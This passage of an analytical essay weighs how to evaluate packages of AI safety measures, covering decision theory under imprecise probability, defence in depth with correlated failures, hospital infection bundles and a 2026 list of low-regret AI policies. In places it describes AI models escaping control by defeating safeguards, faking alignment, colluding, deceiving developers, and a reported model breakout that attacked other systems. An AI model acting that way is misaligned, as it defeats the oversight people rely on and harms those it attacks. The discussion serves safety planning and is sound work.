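Elga accepts this reply in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) and credits the statistician Teddy Seidenfeld and the philosophers Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. He concedes that maxmin expected utility escapes his argument if the chooser foresees the second bet and expects to follow the same rule then. He still objects that someone who follows the rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

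Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that the reply works for any range of probabilities, not just 10% to 80%. The proof requires the chooser to know her own beliefs and to be sure that she will choose rationally the second time, keep the same beliefs about the claim, and remember her first choice. Chandler adds that Elga can't simply appeal to the principle that nobody should choose an option that is worse whatever happens. Refusing both bets is worse than taking both, but the chooser never gets to compare them directly, because she decides on one bet at a time.

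Looser rules fail even with this foresight. One of them permits any option that is best under at least one plausible probability. Chandler considers someone for whom the chance of rain could be 0% or 100%. Whatever she did about bet A, the rule permits her either to take or to refuse bet B, so she can't predict her choice by looking ahead. The rule therefore still allows her to refuse both bets. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who proposed a rule of this type, accepted that result.

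In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) also argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

Mahtani objects to the appeal to foresight on the grounds that people with imprecise probabilities are usually unpredictable, even to themselves. Suppose someone is offered a bet for 45 cents that pays $1 if it rains in London on a given day years from now. She may accept on a whim and could as easily have refused. Someone who can't predict how she will respond to bet B can't treat her decision about bet A as a choice between $5 and nothing. Mahtani thinks rules about plans or sequences could still explain why a sensible person would not refuse both bets, but only if their defenders can answer Elga's objections.

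Her objection is weaker against someone who follows maxmin expected utility at every step, because that person's choices are easy to predict. So Elga's argument shows that a cautious person who judges each choice alone can end up with a result she would reject, but not that everyone must have exact probabilities.

### Policies voted on one at a time

Legislatures often vote on measures separately, and they are less predictable than a person who follows a fixed rule. Members leave, elections change the majority, and a coalition that supports one bill may break up before the next one comes to a vote.

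Suppose legislators follow maxmin expected utility and put the chance of disaster at 40%, but cannot agree on how to divide it between two mechanisms. They reject measure 1 in March because it does nothing about mechanism 2, and measure 2 in June because it does nothing about mechanism 1. Each rejection is correct by their rule if they consider one bill at a time, but they would have preferred passing both measures to passing neither.

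If they look ahead, they will see that once measure 1 is in force, adding measure 2 would lower their highest expected loss from 50 to 20. They would therefore pass it, which makes measure 1 worth passing too. But if the second bill has a chance *f* of failing, their highest expected loss after passing the first is 20 + 30*f*. Doing nothing loses 40, so the first bill is worth passing as long as the second has more than a one-in-three chance of passing. If they have no idea whether the second bill will pass, they must allow for being left with measure 1 alone and a highest expected loss of 50, so under their rule they would again do nothing.

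The legislators can avoid the problem by voting on both measures in one bill. They can also write measure 1 so that it takes effect only if measure 2 passes, so little is lost if the second vote fails. Exact probabilities would also keep them from rejecting both measures, but they don't agree on any.

The comparison with Elga's bets is weaker when the danger may not exist and nobody can say how likely it is. His two bets together win $5 in every case, while the two measures cost 20 and may prove unnecessary. A legislator may be making the mistake Elga describes if she thinks the danger is serious and opposes each measure only because it is incomplete, but not if she votes against both because she thinks AI is safe.

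### Bundles under expected value

Someone who uses exact probabilities and maximises expected value has no reason to hedge. If the costs and effects of two measures add up, the value of the pair is the sum of their separate values. If each mechanism has a probability of 8%, for example, each measure saves 8 on average. Each costs 10, so neither is worth buying. Together they save 16 and cost 20, so the pair isn't worth buying either.

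A bundle can still hide a bad measure behind a good one. Suppose mechanism 1 has a probability of 25% and mechanism 2 has a probability of 2%:

| Choice | Expected saving | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 1 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Measure 2 | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| Both measures | 27 | 20 | 7 |

The package as a whole has a net benefit, but measure 1 produces all of the gain and measure 2 loses more than half of it. The government would therefore be better off adopting measure 1 alone.

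The stronger measure 1 is, the more weak measures the package can include without a net loss. Its net gain of 15 is enough to offset the loss from one measure as weak as measure 2, but not from two. If the danger behind measure 1 were twice as likely, the package could include five such measures and still break even. A favourable estimate for a long list of safeguards is therefore little evidence about any particular item on it.

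There may be political reasons to accept a weak measure anyway. If some legislators will vote for measure 1 only in return for measure 2, the government should take the pair, because a gain of 7 is better than nothing. But it should recognize that including measure 2 to win their votes reduces the gain by 8.

### The marginal test

The remedy is to judge each measure by what it adds to the others. This marginal test is easiest to apply by removing measures from the package one at a time. Removing measure 2 saves 10 and raises the expected damage by 2, so the government should drop it. Removing measure 1 also saves 10 but raises the expected damage by 25, so the government should keep it.

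A genuine hedge passes the test. A government that follows maximin will find that removing either measure raises its worst loss from 20 to 110, so it will keep both. But it must test each measure with the others in place. If it starts with nothing and considers each measure as the first to adopt, it will reject both and never discover that the pair is worth having.

Two people can therefore apply the same test to measure 2 and disagree. One accepts that mechanism 2 has a probability of 2% and drops the measure, while the other thinks the probability could be anything up to 40% and keeps it. They disagree about how much anyone knows about mechanism 2, and they can argue about that directly. They would be less likely to notice this disagreement if they argued about whether the whole package was a good idea.

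In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the finished model with both filtering and good examples gave misaligned answers to 16% of the main questions. The rate would have been 9% if the separate improvements from each had added up. A lab that compared this model only with the unfiltered one would have seen a large improvement and might have credited filtering with part of it, even though good examples alone did about as well.

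Testing a package by removing one measure at a time can also give the wrong answer. Suppose two measures cost 10 each and together save 15, but neither works alone. Removing either one cuts costs by 10 but loses the 15 in savings, so both pass the test, even though the pair costs 20 to save 15. The government should therefore also compare the whole package with doing nothing.

Even that may not reveal the waste. Adding measure 1, with its net gain of 15, to this pair gives a package of three with a net gain of 10. The package now beats doing nothing, and each measure passes the test of removing it alone. The government will find the waste only if it tests removing the two dependent measures together.

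To be certain of finding the best package, the government would have to compare every combination of measures. Fifteen measures have 32,768 combinations, counting the one in which it adopts none. The government can make the task manageable by sorting the measures into groups that don't affect one another. If the fifteen fell into five groups of three, it would have to compare only eight combinations in each group, or 40 in all.

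### Measures that affect one another

To sort the measures, officials need to know how they combine. If two measures save *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> alone and *S*<sub>12</sub> together, their interaction is *S*<sub>12</sub> − *S*<sub>1</sub> − *S*<sub>2</sub>. An interaction of zero means that the effects add up. Suppose a danger has an expected cost of 25 and each measure costs 5:

| How the measures combine | Saved by either alone | Saved by both | Net gain from one | Net gain from both |
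|---|---|---|---|---|
| They work only together | 0 | 20 | −5 | 10 |
| Their effects add up | 10 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| They duplicate each other | 20 | 21 | 15 | 11 |
| They undo each other | 10 | 4 | 5 | −6 |

The clearest case of a package that is justified when its parts are not is a set of measures that work only together, because such a package can be justified even for someone who maximises expected value. For example, one rule might require companies to report dangerous faults to a regulator, and another might let the regulator order a faulty system offline. The reports may prevent very little if the regulator can't act on them, and the regulator won't know when to use its power if it never learns of the faults. Neither rule would be entirely useless alone, because a company might fix a fault it had to report, but most of the benefit could depend on having both.

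An intelligent attacker can make otherwise unrelated measures depend on each other in the same way, because he can switch to whichever mechanism is unguarded. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a hacker will try to cause the disaster. Blocking only one mechanism costs 10 and saves nothing, while blocking both costs 20 and saves 40 on average. The same two measures may therefore need to be assessed together for attacks but separately for accidents.

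Measures that duplicate each other can each look excellent when evaluated separately. In the table, each has a net gain of 15 alone, but adding the second saves only 1 more and costs 5. Two safety tests for the same fault may overlap in this way, especially if they tend to miss the same cases. An official who added up the separate evaluations would expect a net gain of 30 and get 11.

Some measures that are sensible on their own undermine each other. A duty to report every incident gives a regulator information, and a heavy fine for every incident gives companies a reason to be careful. But if the regulator uses the reports to impose the fines, companies have a strong reason to hide what went wrong. The regulator may then lose both the information and most of the deterrent. Removing either rule would improve the package, so officials who apply the marginal test will find the problem if they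 consider how companies will respond.

Costs can interact too. If the same inspectors could enforce measures 1 and 2, the pair might cost 14 instead of 20. Adding measure 2 would then cost only 4, which would be worthwhile if mechanism 2 had a 5% chance, but still not if it had a 2% chance. If both measures needed the same few safety engineers, the pair might cost more than 20.

An advocate who wants a package judged as a whole should therefore be able to explain what connects its parts. One measure may need another at some step, or the measures may share costs. Each may also fill a gap that another leaves, in which case the advocate should explain why nobody can say which gap matters more. If she can't explain any such connection, the government should judge the measures one by one. If she can explain it for only some of them, the government should judge those together and the rest separately.

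Experiments can sometimes measure an interaction directly by testing each intervention alone, both together and neither, as the Finnish trial of beta-carotene and vitamin E did. A regulator could divide companies into four groups in the same way to test two rules against common harms such as data leaks. For a disaster that has never happened, there would be no cases to count, so officials would have to judge whether each intervention depends on the other from how it is supposed to work.

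## How much protection does each added measure bring?

Safety engineers often use several safeguards against the same danger, so that if one fails, another may still prevent an accident. They call this defence in depth. A nuclear power station, for instance, has equipment designed to run reliably, instruments that detect faults, and an emergency plan in case both fail. The value of an extra safeguard depends mainly on whether it would fail at the same time as the others.

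### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of defence in depth comes from the psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares each safeguard to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes are its weaknesses. A hole in one slice rarely matters, because the next slice usually blocks the way. But the holes open, close and move around, and an accident happens when those in many slices briefly line up. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020), Reason developed the model in several steps over about ten years, directly influenced by John Wreathall.

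Reason traces the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are mistakes or violations by the people who deal directly with a patient or a machine, such as a surgeon's slip. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers build into the system, such as an alarm nobody trusts or a ward with too few staff, and they can go unnoticed for years.

A latent condition can weaken several defences at once. If a ward is short of nurses, a tired nurse may misread a prescription and the colleague who should check it may be too busy to look. When both checks fail because of the staffing, this is a common-cause failure. Adding safety systems is also little help against people who can disable them all. Reason mentions the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, where the operators broke the plant's rules and switched off one safety system after another.

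Some critics think the Swiss cheese model, which pictures safeguards as slices with holes, is too simple for complicated accidents. It also leaves out how often the holes line up and let harm through, which a government needs to know before it pays for another safeguard.

### What a common cause does to the odds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both appeal to defence in depth in describing their safety work. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this strategy depends on safeguards failing independently. Suppose ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and a disaster happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that all ten fail whenever one does, that probability is 10%, and nine of the ten safeguards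 add no protection.

No company could confirm by testing that ten safeguards fail together only once in ten billion times. It would need about 30 billion tests without a joint failure to be 95% confident, so the figure rests on the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. If a single cause disables all ten 1% of the time, they fail together at least 1% of the time, which is a hundred million times as often as the figure implies.

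Most real cases lie somewhere between the two extremes. Suppose each safeguard fails half the time, and a common cause disables all of them 30% of the time. In the other 70% of cases they fail independently. Each must then fail in 2/7 of those cases, because 30% + 70% × 2/7 = 50%. The chance that all *n* safeguards fail is

0.3 + 0.7 × (2/7)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the common cause | Percentage points gained from the last one, with the common cause |
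|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 25% | 36% | 14 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 32% | 4 |
| 4 | 6% | 30.5% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30% | almost none |

Because of the common cause, the chance that all the safeguards fail together never falls below 30%, however many the government buys. If a disaster would cost 100 and each safeguard costs 3, a government that believes the failures are independent will buy five, because the fifth still reduces the expected loss by about 3.1. With the common cause, it should stop at three, because a fourth would reduce the expected loss by only 1.2.

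After that, the government would do better to work on the common cause. Reducing the chance of that cause from 30% to 15% would lower the chance that three safeguards fail together from 32% to about 17%. Adding any number of safeguards of the same kind would lower the 32% by less than two points.

A less reliable safeguard can therefore be a better addition than a more reliable one. Suppose the government already has a safeguard that fails 10% of the time. It could add another with the same failure rate, but a shared cause would make both fail together 8% of the time. If it instead added one that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, both would fail together only 3% of the time. Dung and Mai similarly think research should often favour techniques that fail differently from the leading ones, even if those techniques fail more often.

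The size of the common cause is hard to measure. A company can run the same attacks against two safeguards and count how often both fail. If each fails half the time and both fail 36% of the time, their failures are not independent, but there may be no common cause of the kind in the example. Half of the attacks might instead be hard to stop and get past any one safeguard 83% of the time, while the other half get past it 17% of the time. Each safeguard would still fail half the time, and two would still fail together 36% of the time, but ten would fail together only about 8% of the time, compared with 30% in the earlier example. A test of two safeguards cannot distinguish these cases, so the company has to test larger groups of safeguards.

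In a 2023 blog post, Beren argues for stacking many imperfect methods of controlling AI, as engineers build bridges with safety margins and spare supports. He says the weakest assumption is that the safeguards fail independently, because a powerful AI system that wanted to escape control might break them all at once. He gives two reasons why it might not. The system wouldn't know exactly which safeguards it faced and couldn't find out without setting off alarms. Some safeguards would also limit its abilities, making it less able to attack the rest. The second reason is better because it describes a safeguard that strengthens the others. The first requires developers to keep their safeguards secret, which is difficult if they also publish their research and train models on text from the internet.

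### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai went on to ask whether the main techniques for preventing misalignment have the same weaknesses. They chose seven:

- *Human feedback*: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- *AI feedback*: another AI model does the rating, following rules that people wrote.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation*: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger one will learn the intended behaviour and not the supervisor's mistakes.
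- *Debate*: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner.
- *Representation engineering*: researchers find the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it.
- *Scientist AI*: developers build a system that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own.
- *Iterated amplification*: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, trains a better system on the combined results, and repeats the process.

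They then listed seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and judged from the research literature which techniques each condition threatens. These are their ratings:

| Condition | Techniques at risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost in money or performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
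| Models learn early in training to pretend they are aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training on bad answers causes general misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
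| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | – |

Human feedback stops working once a system makes claims that people can't check, but it avoids the risk of collusion between AI systems because it uses only one. Debate is meant to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, but people may one day be as unable to judge a debate between AI systems as a gorilla would be to judge one between humans. Iterated amplification takes a lot of human work because a person has to divide up every task.

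AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical ratings, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. These three techniques are the cheapest, because they fit the way companies already train their models. A company that used all three would still have no technique rated safe against five of the seven conditions.

Scientist AI and iterated amplification differ most from these three, but companies have strong reasons to avoid them. They add no protection if nobody adopts them, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects, which face less competition, might be better placed to develop them. Combining debate with representation engineering would demand less of companies. According to the table, the only condition that threatens both is good behaviour failing to carry over to new situations. However, nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model or that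 developers can fit it into their usual training.

The ratings are the judgement of two researchers, who ran no experiments and call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. Their discussion also contradicts their table in places. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but they rate it as vulnerable to neither in the table, so it may have four weaknesses instead of two. In another passage they treat representation engineering as safe from the problem of new situations, but they rate it as vulnerable in both the table and their detailed discussion. If that passage is right, the pair has no shared weakness.

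Two techniques can share a weakness without failing together. Suppose a condition arises 20% of the time, and each technique fails in half of those cases. Both could fail together in anywhere from 0% to 10% of all cases, depending on how their failures overlap. A yes-or-no table of weaknesses can't narrow that range, so it can't supply the 30% in the earlier calculation. The table is more useful as a warning against judging protection by the number of layers, since three techniques with nearly the same weaknesses may protect people little better than one.

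The study leaves out safety tests, monitoring of models in use, and government controls. Dung and Mai consider these promising additions because they work so differently from training. For example, a monitor might catch a model that behaved well in training but not afterwards, even if every training technique had missed the problem. As a fourth safeguard, one of these would probably add more protection than another way of rating answers.

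### How small harms add up

Each added safeguard also brings its own chance of doing harm. If twenty measures each have an independent 3% chance of backfiring, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97<sup>20</sup>, or about 46%, even though few people would worry about a 3% chance for any single measure.

Common causes change this result too. If all twenty measures would backfire for the same reason, such as companies moving their work to a country without rules, the chance of any backfire is only 3%, but all twenty would backfire together. The average number of backfires is 0.6 with or without a common cause, and the expected damage is also the same if the damage from each backfire adds up.

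Each safeguard added against the same danger brings less benefit than the one before, but the expected harm from backfires does not shrink. In the earlier example with a 30% common cause, the fourth safeguard reduced the expected loss by 1.2. If it has a 3% chance of backfiring and doing damage of 50, its expected harm is 1.5, so the government should refuse it even if it is free. The government should still accept a free third safeguard with the same backfire risk, because that one reduces the expected loss by 4.1.

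A government can limit the damage from a measure that proves harmful by withdrawing it. This is much easier with one new measure than with twenty, because if incidents rise after twenty are adopted together, officials won't know which to withdraw.

### The evidence on accumulated regulation

Burdens accumulate in the same way. If each of fifteen reporting duties takes 2% of a safety team's time, together they take 30%. Economists have tried to measure this effect for regulation as a whole. *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto, 2020) estimates how the growing body of federal rules affected the output of 22 American industries from 1977 to 2012. It uses a model in which growth comes from innovation and investment. In this model, a rule costs more than the money spent on compliance, because a company that spends less on innovation today also has less to build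 on later.

Center for Progressive Reform's *New Study Brings Trickle Down Illogic to Regulatory Costs Estimates* attacks this work for ignoring the benefits of regulation and relying on weak data and methods. The Center is an advocacy group, but its point about benefits is correct. A rule that prevents deaths from air pollution may be well worth having even if it reduces measured output. An estimate can show that rules are expensive in total, but it can't show that there are too many unless it also counts their benefits.

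In 2001 the Canadian province of British Columbia introduced a regulatory budget, which limits the total amount of regulation. *Regulation and Economic Growth* (Coffey and McLaughlin, 2022) compared the change in British Columbia's growth with the change in other provinces over the same period. It found that British Columbia's growth rate rose by about 25% relative to the other provinces, which would take growth from, for example, 2% a year to 2.5%.

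This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all the provinces equally, such as a worldwide boom, but not of other changes that happened only in British Columbia at about that time. The province had also just had a decade of poor growth, so some recovery might have come anyway. The evidence is suggestive, comes from one place, and concerns removing old rules, which may not have the same effect as declining to add new ones.

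Other estimates are weaker. *The Faux Scholarship Foundation of the Regulatory Rollback Movement* (2020), a law review article, argues that two widely cited totals are neither transparent nor reproducible. One of them includes $1.448 trillion for economic regulation alone, a figure the article traces to a badly specified statistical model. The Regulatory Review's *Improving How We Measure Cumulative Regulatory Impact* says that most attempts to measure the combined effect of regulations are imperfect at best, and that many of the researchers who made them already believed regulation was too heavy.

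Officials cannot simply add up the costs of individual rules either. *Three Myths about Federal Regulation* (McLaughlin and Mulligan, 2020) found that published American rules rarely contain numerical estimates of costs or benefits, even though official guidance calls for them.

Rules therefore plausibly cost more together than they appear to cost one by one, but the size of the effect is disputed. None of these studies covers a dozen safeguards for a few AI companies. An official estimating the cost of such a package could learn more by asking those companies how many hours each duty would take and whether the same people would have to do the work.

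### The Michigan hospitals

If a package of measures succeeds, people will want to know which parts worked. Hospitals faced this question with infections from central venous catheters, the tubes that doctors place in large veins to give drugs and take measurements. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports an estimated 80,000 of these infections and up to 28,000 deaths a year in American intensive care units.

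The Michigan programme asked staff to follow five procedures: wash their hands, use full protective coverings when inserting a catheter, clean the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid inserting the catheter at the groin if possible, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. Hospitals also gave staff a checklist and a cart with all the supplies, told them to stop any colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency, and reported infection rates to each team. A set of procedures like this is called a bundle.

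In 103 intensive care units, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 about a year and a half later. The estimated fall was 66% in a statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals.

Pronovost and colleagues could not say which procedures were responsible, because they did not measure the effect of each one or check how faithfully staff followed it. The same units were also introducing a sheet of daily goals for each patient, steps to prevent pneumonia, and a general programme to improve attitudes to safety, any of which might have helped.

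The study doesn't prove that the package as a whole caused the fall either. The researchers could not choose at random which units would start first, because every team wanted to decide for itself when to start. Nearly half of the units supplied no figures from before the programme. But a causal effect is more plausible because units started at different times, the improvement lasted, and the researchers knew of no similar fall outside Michigan in those years.

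American Medical News (2007) reported that Pronovost conceded the result might be due to greater attention to infections rather than the specific procedures. It also quoted an editorial by two doctors who wanted hospitals to adopt all five procedures widely because the costs and effort were so small. Their advice was sensible because evidence and official guidelines already supported each procedure. The same argument would be much weaker for a bundle of AI safeguards that nobody had tested separately.

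### The English hospitals

England then tried to repeat the success with the Matching Michigan programme, which ran from 2009 to 2011. Almost all of the country's 223 intensive care units took part. The organisers divided them into four groups, which joined in turn and received training in preventing infections. In adult units, the rate fell 60%, from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group's first quarter to 1.48 across all groups in the last quarter.

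Infection rates were evidently already falling in units that had not yet started the training, so a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the whole drop to it. When each later group joined, its rate was already close to the level the group before it had reached after training. Rates fell no faster after the training than before it. Infections that patients had picked up before reaching intensive care, which the programme did not target, declined at a similar pace.

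Broader measures were also reducing infections in English hospitals. The government had issued guidance on catheters in 2007, many hospitals had already switched to a better skin disinfectant, and alcohol hand rub was available everywhere. Bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, had fallen by half since 2008.

The training may still have done some good. Its materials were on a public website from the start, so waiting units could copy them, and some may have tried harder because they knew their turn was coming. Both effects would make the waiting units look better and hide a real benefit. Units also differed substantially in how they detected and reported infections, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*. Among the 17 units that investigators checked, the one that tested most took about eight times as many blood samples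 per patient-day as the one that tested least, and a unit that tests less will usually find fewer infections.

The same confusion could easily arise over AI safeguards. Suppose companies adopt ten of them in the year after a frightening accident, and reported incidents then fall by 60%. Supporters of each safeguard will cite the fall as evidence that it works, but more careful staff, better models or less honest reporting could have caused the fall.

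### Trials that separate the parts

Researchers can separate a programme's effect from a general trend by starting it at different sites at different times, in random order. Suppose two groups of hospitals both have 8 infections per 1,000 catheter-days. One group starts a bundle in January and the other waits until July. By June the first group's rate is 4 and the waiting group's is 5. A before-and-after comparison of the first group would suggest that the bundle prevented 4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days. But the waiting group's rate fell by 3 without the bundle, so the bundle prevented only 1.

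For this to work, the waiting group must report its figures from the start and not adopt the bundle early. The English programme fell short on both points. It also grouped hospitals largely by region and put those that could not join earlier into the last group, instead of assigning them at random.

A staggered trial of a bundle still measures only the bundle. To separate two measures, researchers can stagger them in different orders, with some groups starting one measure first and others starting the other. A factorial trial, like the Finnish one of beta-carotene and vitamin E, does this more directly by assigning every combination at random. Suppose a regulator runs one on two rules for AI companies and counts data leaks per 100 companies:

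| | Without rule B | With rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Without rule A | 20 | 19 |
| With rule A | 12 | 11 |

Rule A prevents 8 leaks whether or not companies also follow rule B, and rule B prevents 1. A regulator who imposed both rules at once would see only that leaks fell by 9 in total.

Factorial trials use participants efficiently because every company helps to measure both rules. The five Michigan procedures have 32 possible combinations, so if 103 intensive care units were split evenly among them, each combination would have only about three units. But about 50 units would follow any given procedure and about 50 would not, so each comparison would still use all the units. If researchers can assume that procedures affect one another only in pairs, they need to test only 16 carefully chosen combinations.

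Doctors could not ethically tell half of their colleagues to stop washing their hands, but they could vary the measures whose value was uncertain, such as the daily goals sheet. Random assignment is also possible in this field. *Implementing an extensive central venous catheter bundle* (Raglio, van der Kooi and colleagues, 2013) describes how a hospital in Bergamo, Italy, took part in a randomised study of catheter infections, with nine months of measurements before the new programme began. The programme combined courses for 260 staff, a kit of supplies and a revised protocol, so the results from one hospital could not show which of the three mattered.

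AI companies have an advantage over hospitals because they can test technical safeguards on copies of the same model without putting a patient at risk. A company with three filters could run the same set of attacks against all eight combinations, including no filter. It would learn how much each filter adds to the others, at least against attacks like those in the set. It could then examine the attacks that got past all three filters and look for a shared weakness to fix before paying for a fourth.

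## Which AI policies are called low-regret, and do they meet the test?

A legislature usually has to judge a law before anyone has tried it, unlike a company, which can test its filters before relying on them. In 2026 the Institute for Progress published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues. Most of the recommendations are addressed to the US government, and the writers present them as ones that even people who doubt the danger could support.

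### The case for preparing now

The list responds to an open letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" AI development. They worried about automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If this sped up progress enough, AI systems might gain new abilities in hacking or biology every week, leaving defenders no time to respond. Developers might lose control of models that improved faster than the methods for monitoring them, or one company might become far more powerful than its rivals.

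The Institute for Progress finds good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but much weaker evidence about what will follow. METR, which measures what AI models can do, uses a simple forecasting model to estimate that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration in AI abilities as of August 2026, and full automation might only keep the present trend going. Fist and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

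They want the government to prepare anyway, because the harm could be serious and because a frightened public might otherwise demand crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres. They use "pacing" to mean a conditional plan. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky. If companies did that research, the government would give them incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research or to putting existing AI to use.

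They propose that any measure taken now should meet five criteria:

1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely.
4. It does not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It does not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

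Both no-regret and low-regret policies can meet the third criterion. The second, fourth and fifth criteria each guard against a way a measure could backfire. None of the five depends on how likely a measure is to reduce the danger, so a cheap but useless measure could meet them all.

The 23 recommendations fall into seven areas:

| Area | Recommendations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | A legal duty to report serious incidents |
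| Government capacity | 3 | A larger budget for the federal AI testing centre |
| Risk management | 1 | Guidelines on when to slow automated research |
| Verification technology | 6 | Prizes for ways to check how others use their chips |
| Resilience | 2 | Early warning of new diseases |
| The American lead over China | 7 | Tighter export controls on chips |
| International cooperation | 2 | Talks with China on shared guidelines |

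Four of the proposals differ in how well they fit the low-regret label. To judge each one, the government needs to know what it would lose if the danger is not real, how the measure could do harm, and which risk mechanism the measure is based on.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

The Institute for Progress wants Congress to make AI companies report serious incidents and to protect employees who reveal dangers. Several federal bills would do some of this. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

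The bill would impose only a small burden if the danger turned out not to be real. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and a company with no incidents would have little to report. The reports would also be useful even if no catastrophe ever happened. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and attacked other companies' systems. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's nor New York's law on advanced AI would have required OpenAI to disclose this. Other companies would want to know about such an attack whether or not they believe in larger dangers.

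A reporting duty assumes less about how AI causes harm than most safeguards do, but someone still has to define what counts as an incident. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists four kinds of incident: theft of or unauthorised access to a model's parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A slow harm that fits none of these, such as many products gradually copying one another's errors, could go unreported.

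The reporting duty is most likely to backfire by leading companies to stop looking for incidents, since they can't report what they haven't noticed. A company that cut back its monitoring would then appear safer than a careful one. Whistleblower protection works against this because an employee who saw the cutback could tell the regulator, so the two measures belong together. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act included whistleblower protections, but the summary of the July bill lists no section on them.

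Together, the two measures probably meet the low-regret test. The case for them resembles the one Casper and colleagues made for process rules in the debate over evidence-based AI policy. The measures still need someone with the skill and authority to act on the reports.

### Eighty-four million dollars for a testing centre

That reader could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Department of Commerce office that evaluates AI models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year and earlier proposed a staff of 184. Another think tank, the America First Policy Institute, has suggested $50 million to $100 million.

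The break-even calculation is favourable if the possible loss is very large. To justify $84 million a year, CAISI would have to lower the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster by about 1 in 12,000. For a $1 billion disaster, the smallest amount of property damage that counts as catastrophic in the FRONTIER Act, the chance would have to fall by 8.4 percentage points, which is a large reduction for any office to achieve. But CAISI could also help other agencies with ordinary hacking, financial fraud and export licences, so some of the spending would still be useful if the danger proved unreal.

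The money is the least worrying part of the proposal, and the Institute for Progress puts more weight on CAISI's independence and powers. It wants CAISI to place staff inside the leading companies, advise senior officials directly, and sign contracts with the companies, such as subsidies for their safety teams' computing power. Officials who work in a company's offices will learn things that written reports would leave out, but they may also come to see its problems as the company does. An agency that is paying for a safety programme also has some reason to report that it is going well. If CAISI's approval then reassures everyone else, its mistakes could do far more harm than the loss of its budget would.

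CAISI doesn't need to assume that AI causes harm in any particular way, because staff who study models can turn to new dangers as they appear. This is an advantage under deep uncertainty. However, the Institute for Progress expects that managing an emergency would take substantially more money and staff, so the $84 million budget pays more for noticing problems than for solving them. The budget looks low-regret, but CAISI's powers need separate safeguards, such as a rule that the officials who evaluate a company have no part in its contracts.

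### Technology for checking agreements

The third proposal prepares for an agreement that nobody has made. Suppose the United States and China both wanted to limit automated AI research. Each would gain by cheating, so each would want proof that the other was complying. Today that might require large-scale inspections or shutting down whole data centres. The Institute for Progress wants government, industry and charities to develop less intrusive methods:

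- Meters outside the chips could record how much power a data centre draws, because training a model and running a finished one use power in different patterns.
- Chips could contain secure parts that report how their owners are using them.
- One side could rerun a small random sample of the other's computations, much as a tax office audits a few returns.
- A trusted AI system could inspect confidential records, report only whether the other side had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory.

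None of these is ready. By one optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on the problem.

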